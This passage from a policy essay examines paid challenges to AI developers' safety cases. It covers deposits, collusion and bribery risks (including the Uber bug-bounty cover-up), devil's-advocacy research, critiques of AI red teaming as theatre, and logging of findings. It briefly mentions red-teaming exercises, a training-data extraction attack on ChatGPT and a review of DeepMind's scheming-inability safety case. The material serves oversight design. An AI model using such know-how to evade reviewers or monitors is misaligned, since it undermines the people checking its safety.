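Penalties have worked poorly in software. HackerOne deducts five points from a reporter's reputation for an inapplicable report and ten for spam. Stenberg found that this worried only experienced users, since a newcomer can start again with a new account. Some reporters also disputed the label on their report to avoid losing points. A long ban under a person's real name would be harder to evade but might scare off people with unusual objections. Such bans would be best reserved for fabricating evidence, which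 an honest challenger can easily avoid.

AI could do some of the sorting. *From Reviewers' Lens* tested how well GPT-5, a 2025 model, judged reports of leaked information. It recognised only 29% of the invalid reports, but 86% when it was also shown similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections. It accepted 89% of the valid reports.

At those rates, if 15 of 100 reports were real, the model would pass about 25 to the panel, about 13 of them real. The panel would miss about two real flaws unless someone checked the rejected reports. Newer models may do better, but the result depends on having past rulings to show the model as examples, which a new scheme for safety arguments wouldn't have. Telling the model which products each bounty covered helped much less than showing it examples.

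Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a short explanation in their own words, because people who can't write one probably don't understand the flaw. A scheme for safety arguments could add a ten-minute call to question the challenger. This would expose someone who had only forwarded a model's output, although it would favour confident speakers and take up the panel's time.

### Deposits

A deposit makes a bad objection cost something. The challenger pays it when submitting, gets it back if the panel accepts the objection, and otherwise loses it. If p is the chance of acceptance, B the bounty and D the deposit, submitting is worthwhile on average when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × D, or

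p > D / (B + D)

With a $5,000 bounty, a $250 deposit that is forfeited if the objection fails deters anyone whose chance of success is below about 5%, and a $1,000 deposit deters anyone below about 17%. These figures ignore the cost of finding the flaw and writing it up, which is close to zero for an AI-written objection. Larger bounties need proportionally larger deposits to have the same effect.

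| Bounty | Minimum chance with a $250 deposit | Minimum chance with a $1,000 deposit | Deposit needed for a 5% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 4.8% | 16.7% | $263 |
| $24,000 | 1.0% | 4.0% | $1,263 |
| $400,000 | 0.06% | 0.2% | $21,053 |

The highest bounty in the worked example based on DeepMind's case is $24,000, and the earlier break-even bounty for a difficult search is $400,000. A sponsor offering $400,000 can't filter submissions with a deposit most researchers could afford.

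Even a moderate deposit favors wealthy challengers. Suppose that an objection has a 30% chance of earning $5,000 and the deposit is $1,000. A challenger who submits it gains $800 on average, but a doctoral student with one such objection has a 70% chance of losing $1,000. A firm with fifty such objections, all independent, has about a 98% chance of making money overall. The student may stay away while the firm submits all fifty, of which the panel will reject about 35.

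Errors by the panel make this worse. If the panel wrongly rejects three in ten real flaws and never accepts a false one, a challenger facing the $1,000 deposit needs to be about 24% sure of being right, instead of 17%. This is most likely to discourage objections on which competent judges disagree.

Stenberg considered a refundable fee for curl in 2025. He thought it would slow people down, but he also thought it was hostile to contributors to an open project and that handling the money would be a nuisance. An AI developer could manage the money more easily. To protect honest challengers, the panel should keep the deposit only when an objection is frivolous, and return it when a reasonable objection fails. A university or charity could also pay deposits for people who can't afford them. Both changes require someone to decide which objections are reasonable, but this is quicker than deciding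 which are right.

### What the False Claims Act does differently

The False Claims Act, an American law from 1863, lets private people sue companies that defraud the federal government. They usually receive 15 to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case, and 25 to 30% if they pursue it themselves. If the case recovers nothing, they get no reward.

People who bring these suits don't have to pay a deposit large enough to discourage weak cases. But when someone continues a suit without the government and loses, a court can make them pay the company's legal costs if the suit was clearly frivolous or meant to harass. This is close to a deposit that challengers lose only if they act badly.

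The law has also had trouble with copied claims. In 1943, the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue a group of electrical contractors even though the government said he had taken his case from a criminal indictment. Congress then barred suits based on information the government already had. That stopped the copying but also blocked people who had reported a fraud to the government before suing, and Congress loosened the rule in 1986. A scheme for safety claims could make the same mistake by refusing every objection a developer has already heard, including those from the challenger who first raised them privately.

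Payment on recovery wouldn't transfer well to safety claims. A fraud case involves a sum of money that the court can divide, but a false safety claim may cause no losses until the system causes harm. A sponsor would have to pay the challenger before then, out of its own funds.

The lawyers are the more useful feature. They often work for a share of the award, so they turn away cases they expect to lose. Challengers could use a similar intermediary. Suppose an organisation spends $1,000 checking and writing up each objection it takes on, in return for 40% of any bounty. If the bounty is $5,000, it would take only objections with more than a 50% chance of success, but a $24,000 bounty would let it take those with a chance of just over 10%.

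The challenger would risk no money, and the panel would receive fewer and better objections. Every intermediary might still turn down an odd objection from an unknown person, so the panel should keep some places for people who submit on their own.

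## How could challengers and developers collude, and what prevents it?

Collusion is a secret understanding between a challenger and a developer, or someone who works for the developer, that harms the people who rely on the review. An arbiter can judge only the objections that challengers submit, so a developer may be glad to pay a challenger to withhold a serious flaw. The challenger may earn more this way than by reporting it.

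### Four ways to collude

The most ordinary kind of collusion is a reviewer going easy on a developer to stay on good terms with it. The reviewer gets next year's contract, or continued access to unreleased models, and the developer gets a mild report. This is hard to detect when the reviewer just searched less thoroughly, because there is no hidden finding to discover.

A developer can also pay a challenger more than the bounty to keep quiet about a flaw, and then release its model on time. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to stop checking from paying one to misreport what a check found. In the paper's model, an employer can ignore the first kind of payment if checks are cheap and likely to produce information. Checking a safety case is slow and often turns up nothing, so a sponsor has to worry about both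 kinds.

Planted flaws lead to too many reports rather than too few. An employee who helps write a safety case could plant a mistake, tell a friend where to look and split a $24,000 bounty, making $12,000 each. The developer itself gains nothing and may even be paying the bounty.

Finally, the challenger can drop a serious finding in exchange for the developer conceding several minor ones. At the prices in the worked example based on DeepMind's case, eight wording faults at $3,000 each earn the challenger as much as one flaw that undermines both lines of support. The trade requires no secret payment, and both sides look rigorous because the challenger has published criticism and the developer has accepted it.

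### What a hidden payment does to a supervisor's reports

Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* analysed a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In a safety review, the principal is the public or a regulator, the agent is the developer, and the supervisor is the challenger.

If the principal can see every payment, they can get honest reports cheaply by paying the supervisor a fixed amount, because the supervisor then has no reason to lie. Secret payments can give the supervisor a reason. In Tirole's example, an engineer inspects a sample of the parts that a worker makes. If the owner cuts the worker's pay for faulty parts, the worker and the engineer do best by reporting few faults and sharing the pay the worker would have lost. When the owner can observe only that the parts arrived, the engineer's reports are worthless, so the owner wouldn't hire an engineer.

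The owner can do better by tying the engineer's pay to some later sign of quality, such as customers' complaints. This is hard to do for safety claims about catastrophes, because a model with a badly flawed safety case may not cause a disaster for years, if ever.

Tirole expected most hidden payments to take some form other than cash, because cash is easier to use as evidence. One of his examples is a defence contractor that gives a job to an official it has dealt with. Everyone can see the job, but the contractor can say it hired the official for their talent. An AI company that hired its reviewer could say the same, and it would often be true, because good reviewers are rare.

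Tirole's model has only one supervisor. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) worked out the best contract for a principal who can use both an internal and an external auditor. An outsider who rechecks the internal auditor's work makes a secret deal riskier. But Kofman and Lawarrée assumed that the external auditor never colludes, and the auditors who falsified pollution readings in Gujarat were also outsiders. Tirole similarly points out that if a special unit polices the police, someone has to watch that unit.

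### When does a bounty beat a bribe?

Let R be everything a challenger gains by reporting a flaw, including the bounty and any credit. Let H be the most that the developer would pay to hide it. If H is larger than R, some bribe between the two leaves both sides better off. The reward therefore deters a bribe only if

R > H

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million in profit a week, and a substantiated defeater would delay the release by six weeks. If the developer eventually recovers half of the profit delayed, the delay costs it $30 million. The $24,000 bounty is 1/1,250 of that, and even the $400,000 bounty from the earlier search example is 1/75. A sponsor relying on a bounty alone would have to offer more than $30 million for one flaw to outbid the developer. That is over ten times the yearly cost of the levy scheme described earlier.

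Bounties best protect reports of minor flaws. If a flaw is cheap to fix and causes no delay, the developer has little reason to hide it, so a bounty can easily exceed a bribe.

The condition is even harder to meet if the developer funds the bounty. Hiding the flaw then saves the developer both the bounty and the cost of the delay, so it can always afford to offer the challenger more than the bounty. Setting the money aside in advance solves this only if the developer can't get it back when nobody claims it. Unclaimed money could pay for later reviews.

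Many people would refuse to collude, even for these sums. A researcher who became a challenger out of worry about AI might turn down any amount, but a scheme shouldn't depend on every challenger being like that.

The risk of exposure can do more than the bounty. Let d be the chance that a bribe comes to light, along with the flaw, and let L be the combined loss this would cause the two sides on top of the delay. If the challenger keeps the bribe either way, the reward deters it when

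d > (H − R) / (H + L)

Suppose exposure would cost the developer $100 million in lost business and penalties, and the challenger $1 million in lost earnings. The table shows how likely exposure has to be to deter collusion.

| Reward for reporting the flaw | Chance of exposure needed to deter a bribe |
|---|---|
| $24,000 | 22.9% |
| $400,000 | 22.6% |
| $5 million | 19.1% |
| $15 million | 11.5% |

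Raising the reward from $24,000 to $400,000 makes almost no difference to collusion. A sponsor would do better to spend the extra $376,000 on making secret deals harder to keep.

Very large rewards also invite extortion. If an objection can delay a release while the panel considers it, a challenger could threaten to submit a weak one unless the developer pays. A two-week delay would cost this developer $10 million, again assuming that it recovers half the profit, so it might pay even if its safety case was sound. To prevent this, the panel should decide quickly whether an objection is credible, and delay the release only if it is.

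### How Uber disguised a payment as a bounty

In 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber hid a problem from a regulator by paying for silence through its bug bounty programme. The case is well documented, although the people paid were thieves rather than reviewers.

In 2016, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber's data security over a 2014 breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, testified to the agency under oath on November 4. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had stolen Uber's data, and they demanded a large ransom to delete it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. They had records on about 57 million people and around 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

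Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin that December. This was by far the largest bounty Uber had ever paid, according to an FBI agent in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Summons in a Criminal Case* (2020). The programme's terms didn't allow rewards for people who had taken personal data, and prosecutors put its nominal limit at $10,000, according to GBH's *Former Uber Executive Charged With Paying Hush Money To Conceal Massive Breach* (2020).

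Uber also made the hackers sign non-disclosure agreements, and witnesses didn't remember it requiring them for any other bounty. The agreements falsely stated that the hackers had taken no data. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", and he hid the breach from the agency and from the Uber lawyers dealing with the agency.

Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Uber's security staff said they had used the payment to find out who the hackers were and make sure they destroyed the data. Uber did identify both hackers in January 2017. But after the cover-up, the hackers broke into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data as well.

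The secret lasted about a year, until Uber's new chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. Without that change of leadership, it might have lasted much longer. In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the agency's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*.

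Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. Courthouse News quotes his lawyer telling the judges that "There is no bug bounty purity test." The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025) that permission has to exist at the moment of access. The judges warned that otherwise hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the company rewrite its bounty terms to make the theft legal. A company could also retroactively withdraw an honest researcher's permission. In its *Order List* (2026) for June 29, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, which ended the appeal.

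Prosecutors could charge Sullivan because the hackers had committed a crime and a federal investigation was under way. Uber also accepted that it had a duty to tell the agency about the breach. If a developer paid a challenger to keep quiet about a weak inference in a safety case, there might be no crime, no investigation and no duty to disclose. A sponsor should therefore ban such payments in its contracts with the developer and the challenger, rather than rely on the criminal law.

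The published record of rulings should also include the amount and date of every bounty. A prosecutor told the appeals court that Sullivan had to make the programme private and raise its maximum bounty tenfold to pay the hackers. Outsiders would have been more likely to question the payment if it had appeared in a public list.

### Could someone plant an error in a paper?

A commenter on *The ERROR project* asked whether researchers could make mistakes on purpose, tip off a friend and share the reward. One of ERROR's leaders replied that the project doesn't let authors nominate their own papers or name their reviewers. The scheme would therefore work only if the organisers chose that paper and picked the friend to review it.

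The author would also have to plant a serious error in an important paper, wait years for it to collect citations, and then lose the paper. Elson, one of the founders, called this "a bad trade" for a few thousand francs. Even with the highest fee and bonus, the reviewer would have only 3,500 francs to share.

The commenter replied that the scheme might later cover recent papers in the news, or papers that journals hadn't yet published. This objection is fair, and it applies to safety cases. Challengers would ideally review a safety case in the weeks before a release, so an employee who planted a flaw wouldn't have to wait years. The bounty could also be much larger, and the developer could correct the mistake without retracting anything.

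ERROR's two rules would still help, but an open bounty can't stop a friend from entering. The arbiter could ask for dated notes showing how the challenger found the flaw, and the developer could keep a record of who wrote each part of the case. A challenger who repeatedly went straight to mistakes by the same author would then look suspicious.

A sponsor could also divide a fixed sum among everyone who finds a flaw. Paying for a planted flaw would then reduce the other challengers' shares, which would give them a reason to expose it. Tirole notes that organisations often use fixed pots because they make collusion harder, though a supervisor can still favour friends when dividing the money. However, challengers couldn't know in advance how much they would be paid for a flaw.

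### Safeguards when few people are qualified

**Random assignment** stops a developer from rewarding a lenient review team with more work. It was part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, though the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. If only three teams are qualified, a developer can still try to befriend all of them. It could also allege a conflict of interest to remove the strictest team, so the body that assigns teams should rule on such objections.

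Rotating challengers makes it harder for them to exchange favours with developers over time. Tirole argues that secret deals are easier to enforce in long relationships, because each side can punish the other later. He points to French civil servants who move between organisations, and to anonymous journal referees, who usually deal with an author once. These examples illustrate the argument but don't measure the benefit. Gujarat's old limits on repeat audits didn't prevent false reports, so rotation seems weak when the party under review picks the next reviewer.

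Rotation also wastes expertise. If a new team spends 20 of its 80 working days a year learning how a developer's systems work, changing teams every year uses a quarter of the working time on learning, compared with about a twelfth if teams change every three years. With only three teams rotating yearly, each team returns after two years away, so it still has some reason to please the developer.

With several challengers who don't know each other, a developer can't be sure that one bribe will be enough. But the challengers may not find the same flaws. If five people each have a 10% chance of finding a flaw, and one of them finds it, there is a 66% chance that none of the other four does. Buying that person's silence is then worth about $20 million to the developer in the earlier example, down from $30 million but still far more than any likely bounty. Each extra team would also add about $120,000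 to the cost of a review. In a small field, the challengers may well guess who the others are.

Publishing findings by default makes it harder for a developer to pay a challenger to stay silent, but only if the challenger has written the flaw down. Challengers could give the arbiter a dated copy of their notes before they discuss any findings with the developer. A developer that wanted to hide a flaw would then have to corrupt the arbiter too. The notes would also reveal whether a challenger had agreed to report minor flaws in place of serious ones. Sharing notes with an arbiter would conflict with confidentiality terms like those in OpenAI's biology bounty, and some developers might respond by giving challengers less access.

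A sponsor can also insert known flaws into a safety case and see whether reviewers report them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested AI models in much this way, using papers with one error each. Suppose a careful reviewer reports 60% of these flaws and a lenient one reports 20%. If a sponsor at first thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be careful or lenient, and the reviewer then fails to report three inserted flaws in a row, the chance that the reviewer is lenient rises to 89%.

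Seeded flaws are better at catching lazy reviewers than bribed ones. The developer knows its own safety case and can tell a bribed reviewer which flaws the sponsor added. The reviewer then reports those and hides any real flaws. A sponsor could avoid this by testing reviewers on a fictional case, but that would show only how well they work when nobody is bribing them. Convincing flaws also take experts time to write, and the sponsor has to remove them before anyone relies on the case.

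The most likely hidden payment in AI seems to be the promise of a later job. In the earlier example, a job at an AI company was worth an extra $600,000 over three years, more than most challengers could hope to earn from bounties. If reviewers had to wait a year before joining a company they had reviewed, such a promise would be less valuable and harder to rely on.

It would also put people off reviewing, because the companies under review are among the main employers in the field. The levy scheme in the earlier example needs about seven full-time reviewers, and paying each of them $200,000 to wait a year would cost $1.4 million, nearly half of the scheme's yearly budget. A ban that covered only the developer they had most recently reviewed would restrict them less, since they could still work for its competitors. Reviewers should also have to disclose any job talks with a developer and immediately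 stop reviewing its work.

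## When does a paid challenge change nothing?

A challenger can turn down every bribe, report a serious flaw and still have no effect if the developer decided to release the system before the review began. Critics call this kind of review theatre because it reassures the public but can't change the decision. Nobody seems to have measured how common it is among AI developers. Since 1969, however, management researchers and psychologists have studied the related question of whether groups decide better when someone is assigned to object.

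### Experiments with assigned critics

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for groups of four to analyse a business case. Some groups worked towards consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which critics attack a proposed plan, or dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also propose an opposing plan. Judges rated the plans and underlying assumptions from both of these methods higher than those from the consensus groups, but the members who used them were less satisfied.

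Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same advantage among middle managers. Managers who argued rethought their assumptions more but accepted the group's final decision less readily. Practice helped groups make better decisions in less time, so a developer's staff may get more from their third challenge than from their first.

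One explanation is that arguing brings out what individual members know. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups that argued produced better recommendations than their average member did alone, while consensus groups did not.

A later replication, Chanin and Simko's *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), was less favourable to devil's advocacy. It used the 1986 design with a business game, 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research than all the others, including those using devil's advocacy. Contrary to the 1986 result, people who argued were more satisfied than those who sought consensus. This is weak evidence against the earlier experiments, because only two groups of managers tried each method and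 investing more doesn't necessarily mean a better decision.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people who heard from an assigned critic, or devil's advocate, made better judgements than people who didn't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy while studies inside organisations favour dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad also points out that the experiments, mostly with students, leave out leadership. They therefore can't show whether a chief executive who wants to release a product would listen to an assigned critic.

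### Does the critic have to mean it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Nemeth describes an experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants favoured a low amount. The messages they saw from the others were scripted, and in some groups one writer argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this was the writer's real opinion, and others knew the experimenter had asked for it.

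People who thought the dissent was real considered both sides of the case. Those who faced the same arguments from a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same script each time. Participants came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they faced the real dissenter. The benefit disappeared when the experimenter had asked the accomplice to make the argument, even if everyone knew that the accomplice believed it.

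Other researchers have found a similar pattern. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Initial disagreement among members reduced confirmation bias in a group's search for information more than devil's advocacy did. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups of three that repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups were less likely to persist with a losing choice if their members disagreed beforehand and one of them played devil's advocate. A formal role may work best when it gives people permission to voice doubts they already have.

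Real disagreement doesn't reliably improve decisions either. Four decades of research on disagreement among managers have produced inconsistent findings, according to *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018). De Dreu and Weingart write that the benefits fade quickly as conflict intensifies.

These results are compatible because an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. They mostly concern how a group thinks after hearing an objection, but an arbiter can check a miscounted survey answer regardless of why the challenger reported it. Sincerity probably matters more for objections that depend on judgement, since a developer's staff can dismiss these as what the challenger was paid to say.

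This is a reason for sponsors to hire people who doubted the safety claim before being offered money, and to let them choose what to attack. Nemeth's experiments varied whether someone had asked the critic to object, but didn't test payment. A sponsor could test the effect of payment by sending the same defeater to several teams of engineers and telling a random half of them that its author was paid to object.

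### The CIA's search for a devil's advocate

Managers may also prefer forms of criticism that won't trouble them. After American intelligence agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked his staff for a way to build an automatic challenge into their analysis. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes what happened next.

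Colby's staff interviewed current and former managers and listed options ranging from an occasional challenger to a large new office. They reported in November 1974 that managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real impact. One official asked what anyone could do with a devil's advocate's conclusion: "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it?" In February 1975, a general on Colby's staff proposed, as a compromise, that a senior officer challenge only the most important, controversial or risky assessments. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

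In 1976, outside teams competed with government analysts to assess the Soviet threat. Two of the teams examined missile accuracy and air defences, and worked constructively with the analysts. The third examined the much broader subject of Soviet objectives and wrote a long polemic, which soon leaked. This is only one episode, but it suggests that challengers are more useful when they have a specific claim to examine.

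American agencies later promoted devil's advocacy and similar techniques widely, but RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that the agencies had made little effort to measure whether these techniques improved their analysis.

### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six AI red-teaming exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and early versions of Anthropic's Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that red teaming is valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater".

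All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The exercises may still have led to adequate fixes, but outsiders often couldn't tell because the companies gave few details. Feffer and colleagues also noted that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders might recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it.

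They proposed that every report on red teaming should cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the system had undergone. Practice in 2025 and 2026 meets only part of this standard. Anthropic and HackerOne published results for the attacks on Anthropic's filters, and SecureBio published OpenAI's response to its findings, but OpenAI didn't say whether anyone had won its earlier biology bounties.

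Feffer and colleagues also listed questions to settle before an exercise, including how much risk is acceptable, and questions for afterwards, including who is responsible for fixing each problem. OpenAI's promise to fix and retest reported jailbreaks partly answers the question of responsibility, but it isn't a rule for when a jailbreak should stop a release.

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and responds with lessons and case studies from the company's own exercises. A count of how many of those exercises delayed a release or changed a product would more directly answer the criticism that red teaming is just for show.

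### How findings lose their effect

A developer can prevent awkward findings by **narrowing a challenge's scope**. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on technical weaknesses in models, although red teaming began as a way to question whole plans. Tight deadlines narrow the scope further. In some of the exercises Feffer and colleagues studied, people had 30 to 50 minutes for each task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

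**Late reviews** can't affect a release that has already happened. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case appeared in April 2026, ten months after DeepMind published its summary document for the model. The reviewers expected developers to want quicker reviews but weren't sure these were possible. Some delay is avoidable, since each of the six reviewers worked only one day a week. Working full time, they could have put in the same hours in about thirteen working days, though some steps had to wait for others.

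Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or closely related work. They recommend red teaming throughout a system's development, which would let developers act on findings while the system is still easy to change. They also warn that red teaming can become a formality that uses up the resources meant for finding real risks.

Findings can also be ignored because **nobody has to answer them**. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety framework 10% for its use of external auditors, because the framework said only that outside red teams might get access and didn't specify their independence. It scored zero for oversight because it mentioned no board committee or other body to oversee decisions about risk. A challenger's report to such a company could go straight to the people who want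 to release the product.

Publishing a flaw may help to get a response. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. The researchers told OpenAI, then published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI made the attack harder only after the paper was published.

A developer can also fix many minor flaws and publicize the fixes as proof of its openness. The fixes may be worthwhile, but they distract from any serious finding the developer has not addressed.

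### Can an ignored finding still be useful?

Even if a developer ignores a finding, other people may use it. A regulator can ask about it before the next release, and later reviewers can begin with the unanswered objections. If the system causes an accident that a challenger described a year earlier, the developer would find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. But these benefits depend on people being able to find a record of the finding, so confidentiality terms as broad as those of OpenAI's biology bounty would remove most of them.

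A decision can also stay the same after a fair hearing. Until 1983, the Catholic Church had a traditional devil's advocate, an official who argued against proposed saints. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics, to make the case against her. The Church listened and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that Hitchens's criticism led to closer scrutiny of the evidence, but outsiders can't easily check this.

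A review that rarely changes anything can still be worth paying for. Suppose a hypothetical review costs $120,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw, and that acting on the flaw would prevent $10 million of harm on average. The review is worthwhile if the developer would act on such a flaw more than 6% of the time. At 10%, it prevents $200,000 of harm on average, $80,000 more than it costs.

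However, a review can make regulators and customers trust a system more than they should. If this causes more than $80,000 of harm on average, they would be better off without the review.

### Could criticism lead developers to publish less?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that its criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases in future. The reviewers tried to reduce this risk by keeping the criticism constructive and supporting it with evidence.

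There is little evidence about how large this risk is. Anthropic gave METR closer access after METR had criticised its reports, but other companies might react differently. Developers might also keep publishing but make their claims vaguer. DeepMind's case was easier to attack because it set out its argument clearly, so a regulator that ranked developers by the number of defeaters accepted against their cases would favour the most secretive ones.

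Reviewers can be polite and let developers check the facts before publication. But if they leave out serious findings to keep developers cooperative, they are no better than the lenient auditors in Gujarat. A better safeguard is to put developers at a disadvantage if they don't publish, for example by having regulators and large customers treat an unpublished safety case as no evidence of safety.

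### How to check whether a challenge had an effect

**A decision rule**, published before the challenge begins, makes it harder to run a challenge just for show. For example, a developer could promise that if the arbiter accepts a defeater that leaves the main claim without adequate support, it will delay release until the arbiter also accepts the developer's answer. The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly recommend establishing which decision a safety case is meant to support and explaining what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. A developer could still write a rule that almost nothing would trigger, but outsiders could see this before the results came in.

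**A public log** would add to the published record of rulings by listing who is responsible for each accepted finding, the deadline, and whether anyone checked that the fix worked. Developers may resist publishing this much. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Reuters report from October 2026 about a fight over what independent reviews of AI make public. A log could leave out dangerous details and still show that a serious finding has gone unanswered for six months.

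Anyone could use the log to calculate **the share of findings that changed a claim, a safeguard or a release date**. The overall share can mislead, as these two imaginary developers show.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor findings accepted | 16 | 2 |
| Minor findings that changed the wording of a claim | 16 | 1 |
| Serious findings accepted | 4 | 3 |
| Serious findings that changed a safeguard or release date | 0 | 3 |
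| Share of all findings that changed something | 80% | 80% |

Developers A and B each acted on 80% of the findings, but A ignored every serious finding and B acted on all the serious ones. The log should therefore report serious findings separately. It should also show whether the developer changed a safeguard or narrowed a claim.

A developer might also take credit for changes it had already planned. To prevent this, it could give the arbiter a sealed copy of its release plan before the challenge, including the release date and the safeguards it intends to use. The arbiter would publish the plan afterwards, alongside what the developer did. The challenge may not have caused every difference between the two, but if there are no differences and the arbiter accepted several serious findings, the developer should have to explain why it didn't change the plan.
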